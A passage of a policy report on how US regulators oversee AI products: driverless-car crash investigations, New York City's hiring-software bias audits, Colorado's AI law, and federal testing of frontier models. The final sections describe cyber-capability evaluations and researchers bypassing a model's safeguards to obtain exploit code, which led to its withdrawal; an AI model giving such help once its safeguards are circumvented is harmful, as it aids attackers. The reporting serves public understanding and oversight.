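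Two million dollars was a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the California permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in its main market. The permits hadn't prevented the crash, though. Less than two months before it, the Public Utilities Commission had voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The permits were useful mainly because the state could withdraw them from one company quickly, without first proving a defect under federal law, while Waymo's cars kept operating in the city.

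The reporting duty similarly helped NHTSA, which could penalize Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports without having to prove that the software was defective. Proving a defect usually takes much longer.

### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, after one of its cars in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car hadn't hit anyone, so Waymo had no crash to report under the standing order.

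Schools in Austin had better information because their buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during pickup and drop-off hours. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service during school hours, saying its recent software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

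In a software recall, a company can update every car before it files the recall. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all 3,067 affected cars had received the update by November 17, more than three weeks before Waymo filed. Remote updating delivered the fix much faster than an ordinary recall, which would require thousands of owners to visit a garage. It also meant that no outside body had checked whether the fix worked before Waymo declared the repair complete.

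The fix was not enough. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

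On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If so, later changes may have solved the problem, but NHTSA did not formally examine whether the first fix had worked until nearly a year after it was made.

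Another hazard, driving into closed roadways, led to two recalls in 2026. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, it recalled 4,488 after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a final fix. This protects people better than the school-bus remedy did, because it keeps the cars out of the dangerous situation while engineers work on the software.

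### Tesla's driver-assistance software

For Tesla, the crash reports worked more as NHTSA intended. Four of them led the agency to open an investigation in October 2024 into whether FSD can handle sun glare, fog and airborne dust. From mid-2021, Tesla moved from using both radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warns the driver in time.

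By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either gave no warning about its cameras or gave one only just before impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

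Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The seven-month gap between the crash and the report doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the reporting duty starts when a company learns of a crash. The timing of the update suggests that having to describe a death to a regulator can make a company pay more attention to a problem, though it doesn't prove that filing the report caused Tesla to act. Tesla also told NHTSA about limits in its internal data that, in the agency's view, could have led the company to under-report crashes.

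In July 2026, NHTSA was still gathering evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for test results, internal messages, crash videos and everything related to a company document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency thinks this document bears on what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. By then the investigation had lasted 21 months without a recall, and customers were still using the software.

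A second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). A third examines Tesla's crash reporting, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026, one petitioner sent NHTSA three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

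### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Comparing the safety of driverless cars and human drivers requires crash rates per mile for both on similar roads. The strongest published evidence of this kind is on Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers all of the company's driving with no one at the wheel up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It uses the crashes Waymo reported under the standing order and compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, which are based mostly on police records.

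Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The pedestrian figure matches Waymo's claim, when it announced the school-bus recall, that its cars had twelve times fewer such crashes than human drivers (Campus Safety Magazine, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, 2026).

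Waymo employees wrote that study, which is a good reason for caution. A second study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, while human drivers would have been expected to produce about 26 over the same distance. Insurance claims depend less on whether anyone called the police, and an insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, though Waymo was involved in this study too.

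The evidence on deaths is still weak. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over the first study's 56.7 million miles. The study also left out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had trouble, as its recent recalls show. Its findings don't apply to Tesla's FSD, which works differently and relies on a human to catch its mistakes.

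Even with those limits, the size of the injury reductions makes it likely that Waymo's cars are safer than typical human drivers on the city streets they serve. Oversight that keeps such cars off the road therefore also leads to deaths and injuries. If a rule delayed a billion miles of driverless travel and people drove those miles themselves, about 12 people would die at the national fatality rate. If the software would have halved the risk, the delay would cause about six of those deaths, plus many more injuries.

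*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study by the research organization RAND, made this argument by modeling possible futures. In most scenarios, allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than average human drivers saved more lives in the long run than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The model assumes that someone can tell when the cars have become safer. Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash report and the investigation of Tesla both show why a company's word isn't enough to establish that.

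The case for deploying driverless cars quickly is strongest for a company with a good measured safety record, and it doesn't extend to that company's competitors. California took Cruise's cars off the road but let Waymo keep operating, so the delay fell mainly on the company whose safety was in doubt. A general moratorium would also have lost the benefits of Waymo's cars.

### What other AI products lack

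The crash order works partly because a crash is easy to define, and nobody has to decide whether the software was to blame before reporting it. Adverse event reports for medical devices, by contrast, depend on someone suspecting that the device contributed to an injury. If software that reads scans misses a tumor, the patient and the doctor may not find out for years, and may never connect the missed diagnosis to the software.

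Harm from other AI products is even harder to count. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, there is no obvious event like a collision for the employer to report, and a chatbot developer may not know what a user did after a conversation ended. California now requires developers of frontier models to report certain serious incidents, but the federal government has no equivalent of the crash order for AI products in general. A useful order would have to cover events that a company can observe and can't easily dispute, such as a user telling a chatbot about a plan for suicide. It would also raise privacy problems that crash reports mostly avoid, because a conversation reveals far more about a person than a crash does.

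The standing order doesn't collect the total miles each system drives, so nobody can fairly rank companies by its raw crash counts. In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including FSD and manual driving. For a chatbot, a comparable figure might be the number of conversations about health or self-harm. Developers could estimate that number, but they have no general federal duty to disclose it.

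Even for cars, the reporting duty is temporary. NHTSA's current order, issued in 2025, will lapse in 2028 unless the agency renews it.

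## Hiring software: New York City's mandatory bias audits

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how applicants of each sex and race fare under it. The city enacted the rule, Local Law 144, in late 2021. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). So far, the law has produced few audits and no reliable evidence that hiring has become fairer.

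### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies, not to the companies that build the software, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. It covers *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion.

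The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- lets the output overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had reached

The employer hires the auditor, who can't have helped build or distribute the tool and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The auditor has to report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women, but doesn't have to report them by age or disability.

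Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

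The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The city code, as reproduced by American Legal Publishing, sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under this law.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men (40%) and 120 of the women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

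That is below the 0.8 threshold in the *four-fifths rule*, an EEOC guideline that employers and regulators customarily use as a rule of thumb. A ratio under 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is illegal.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.75 ratio but sets no passing score, so the employer can keep using the tool. One of the examples in the city's rule is an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in that audit, which would still satisfy the law. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, and one more high score would have raised their ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures but often leaves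 Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without a ratio.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. An employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 20, and women could score above the median as often as men while hardly any of them reach the top 20.

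Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a published ratio may reveal little about the employer that posted it. If there isn't enough real data, they can use test data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found test data that included randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show whether the real tool is biased.

### Few employers publish audits

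In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email.

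The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer without one might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one.

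The narrow definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. If two companies use the same program, one that gives its score more weight than any other factor needs an audit, while one that weighs the score equally with a recruiter's rating does not. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

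Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio of 0.75 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the rest, although this doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad ones.

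Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), searched for much longer and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result conflicts with the earlier study less than it appears to, because a full audit can report more than 20 ratios and a single low one, perhaps for a very small group, puts the audit in the 53%. Neither study can be used to estimate how many hiring tools are biased.

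The published ratios are even less certain because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 1.0. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 40/150, or about 27%, and the ratio would be 0.67. Using extreme assumptions like these, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

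The law has changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the recruiters who took over the screening may be more biased than the software, and the city doesn't require audits of recruiters.

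### The city's enforcement

DCWP mostly waits for complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency had received few and would keep taking an "education-first approach". She also testified that the agency has no special expertise in AI or discrimination and received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

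The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. In one case, the hotline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

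The Comptroller's auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one problem. These included issues with the bias auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. DCWP had arranged to get technical help from the city's technology office but hadn't used it for these reviews.

No one has ruled on those 17 potential violations, so the number of actual violations may be lower. But the sample probably makes compliance look better than it is. The 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the ACLU's lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison left out every employer that had published nothing.

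DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found. Because the agency won't look for violations, its lack of evidence doesn't show that employers are complying, though a proper search would take money and expertise that the city hasn't provided.

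It is also unclear how much DCWP could do with more money. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. A better law could avoid some of this difficulty. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. That would also stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some now do.

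### Discrimination law and the Workday case

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for its audits, so it depends on discrimination law to penalize employers for bad results. When the city passed the law, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) seemed likely to help. In 2022 the EEOC issued guidance on how disability law applies to hiring software, and in 2023 it added guidance on race and sex discrimination. It also reached a $365,000 settlement that year with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants.

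In early 2025 the EEOC removed both guidance documents from its website. The law didn't change, but employers lost an official explanation of how it applies to these tools. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement matters more. An impact ratio measures unequal results, not intent, so it is evidence for a disparate-impact claim, which the government has become less willing to bring. The retreat doesn't protect a company that deliberately programs its software to reject older people, as in the iTutorGroup case.

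Job applicants can still sue, and the most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). A central question is whether Workday acted as an agent of the employers that use its software. More than 11,500 organizations use it, so a ruling against Workday could affect far more hiring than a ruling against one employer.

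In May 2025, the federal court in Northern California let the age discrimination claim against Workday go forward provisionally as a *collective action*, which other applicants can choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. At a hearing in June 2026, the judge called it "odd" for Workday, a California company, to argue that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The court refused to dismiss the claims that month, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

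On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to reject nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says its customers decide whether to switch on the disputed features and whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

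Workday also notes that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, and their accounts aren't evidence of whether the software made rejection more likely. Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger, but it also shows how hard it is for applicants to learn what happened to their applications. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether the software discriminates.

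New York City's law would give these plaintiffs only limited help. Some of them could learn from its notices that software had assessed their applications, but its audits leave out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley sued. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Illinois employers must also tell workers when they use AI for such decisions, though the state has postponed the detailed rules on notice. But Illinois doesn't require an audit that might reveal discrimination, and New York City sets no limit on the results of its audits. A law that required audits and prohibited discriminatory results would be harder to evade.

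### Colorado's wider law

Colorado tried to go further than either with a 2024 law to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. The law placed duties on both the developers of these systems and the companies that use them. It never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

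The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating the technology to regulating its results. That may be a better design, but the new law is also narrower, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026). More than two years after Colorado first passed an AI law, neither version had protected anyone.

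Even the January date is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the xAI lawsuit had led to a suspension of enforcement. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still expected that companies would have to comply from January 1.

Business groups say they need more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the Colorado attorney general's October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules come out. The attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind him and that the state hasn't estimated what compliance will cost. Other critics worry about conflicts with existing laws,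 according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The complaint about timing is reasonable, since companies can't build a compliance system around rules that are still changing, but every delay leaves applicants without the law's protections for longer.

The privacy advocacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations want stronger rules. One argument for their position is the draft's requirement for meaningful human review, which would let an applicant ask a person to reconsider a decision without first proving discrimination. The review would be worth little, though, if the reviewer simply approved whatever the software recommended.

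The two sides also disagree about which tools the law should cover, the same issue that weakened New York's law. Colorado's draft rules would presume in some circumstances that a tool had materially influenced a decision, and the Chamber wants that presumption narrowed. A broad presumption would cover some tools that barely affect the outcome, and their users would bear the cost of compliance. But it would also make it harder for a company to exempt itself by playing down its use of the software.

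## Frontier models: testing by a small federal center

The federal government's main tester of frontier models is a small center in the Commerce Department. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it can't delay or stop the release whatever it finds. In June 2026 the administration forced one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a launch, but it used powers that the center doesn't have.

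### What the center may do

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the new version as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes President Trump's order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center's name changed again after that order, in the fall of 2026.

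NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they leave out discrimination, bad medical advice and most of the other harms that worry the public. The center also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors. The listed duties don't include any power to license or block a model. The center is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

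The center's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. That is good coverage for a voluntary scheme, but a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

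### How the center tests a model

Most of the center's published evaluations are of Chinese models, which it can test without an agreement once they are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone download and run it, by July 27. The center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems and published the results on July 23 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

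One test used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. At the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

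For the other test, the researchers gave the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

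Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores do not measure what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. This matters less for Kimi K3 because anyone who downloads its weights can try to remove its safeguards. The warning was useful to people who defend networks, but it gave neither government a way to keep the weights offline.

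Independent tests can also correct a developer's own figures. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported in 2026 that its V4 model was competitive with leading American ones. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so that it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion, and included some that would have been hard for the developer to train for. V4 did worse on several of these. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the overall result in its title. CAISI is charged with promoting American AI and so has an interest in that finding, which makes choosing the tests in advance more valuable.

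### Fewer reports and a line to the White House

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt was not complete, because the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out later, but both models are Chinese. In early December the Kimi K3 assessment was still the latest model evaluation on NIST's list of AI news.

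The center still publishes guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the center issued in October with the two security agencies, recommends ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. A November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. Such documents can improve a developer's tests, but the public can't learn from them how any particular model performed.

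Members of both parties have objected to the silence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on June 30 asking it to let the center resume publishing, and praised the center's public work on the security flaws of Chinese models (Budd, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department in August. He objected to the lack of a permanent director and asked for the reasons behind reported decisions to remove documents about the center's testing agreements and to block its assessments.

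The center is short of money and stable leadership, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to the AP, though Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House ousted both men. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million, but estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do the work that the administration's AI plan assigns to it.

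The AP also reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

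Both could be right. A larger budget would let the center test more models more thoroughly, and a president is more likely to act on a warning from an office he knows. But as long as the center publishes so little, outsiders can't tell whether somebody has softened a finding. The hopeful reading would be easier to believe if the reports resumed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the center in law, making it somewhat harder for an administration to neglect or redirect it.

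### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had already given the government a preview of the model, shortly after Trump's June 2 order on voluntary testing. Anthropic says the US government was also among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

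Then researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter requiring a license for foreign users. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone.

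Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Commerce did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed to the department's powers over weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly uses those powers to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers.

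By the end of the month, Mayer Brown had identified the two provisions the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

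In its first statement, Anthropic did not mention the exploit code, the part of the Amazon report that best supported David Sacks's talk of a near-working cyberweapon. The company later answered more persuasively that all eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, and withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique out of foreign hands.

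Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26. In his second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

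Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's center tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers judged both "extraordinarily strong". If so, it would be awkward for the administration that its own experts praised the protections whose weakness had led to the withdrawal. But only Anthropic has reported this judgment, and it had every reason to report it favorably.

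### The request to OpenAI

The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, a developer that Mayer Brown doesn't name, evidently OpenAI, announced a staged launch. It had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The company called this a "short-term step" that would lead to wider release within weeks.

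Commerce restricted Anthropic with a legal order, which one of Anthropic's customers could ask a court to strike down. OpenAI apparently received only a request, which left little for a court to review. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline, and could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it refused. HSF Kramer raises the same doubt about the whole pre-release review process, since Anthropic had cooperated with it and received the order anyway.

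Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. OpenAI went ahead with a wider launch, and neither company's case led to a published standard for later cases.

### The dispute over presidential regulation

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, they argue that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

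The secrecy continued after June. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce key documents. Some details of a cyberweapons test should stay secret, but it is harder to see why the public can't know which models the framework covers or what happens when one fails.

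Accountability suffers when an order applies to only one company. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and according to Just Security, some observers suspected the government of singling the company out. The Amazon report was a legitimate reason to look at Fable, so that history doesn't prove a political motive. But Commerce never publicly explained why Anthropic's models needed controls and comparable ones did not. A published test applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

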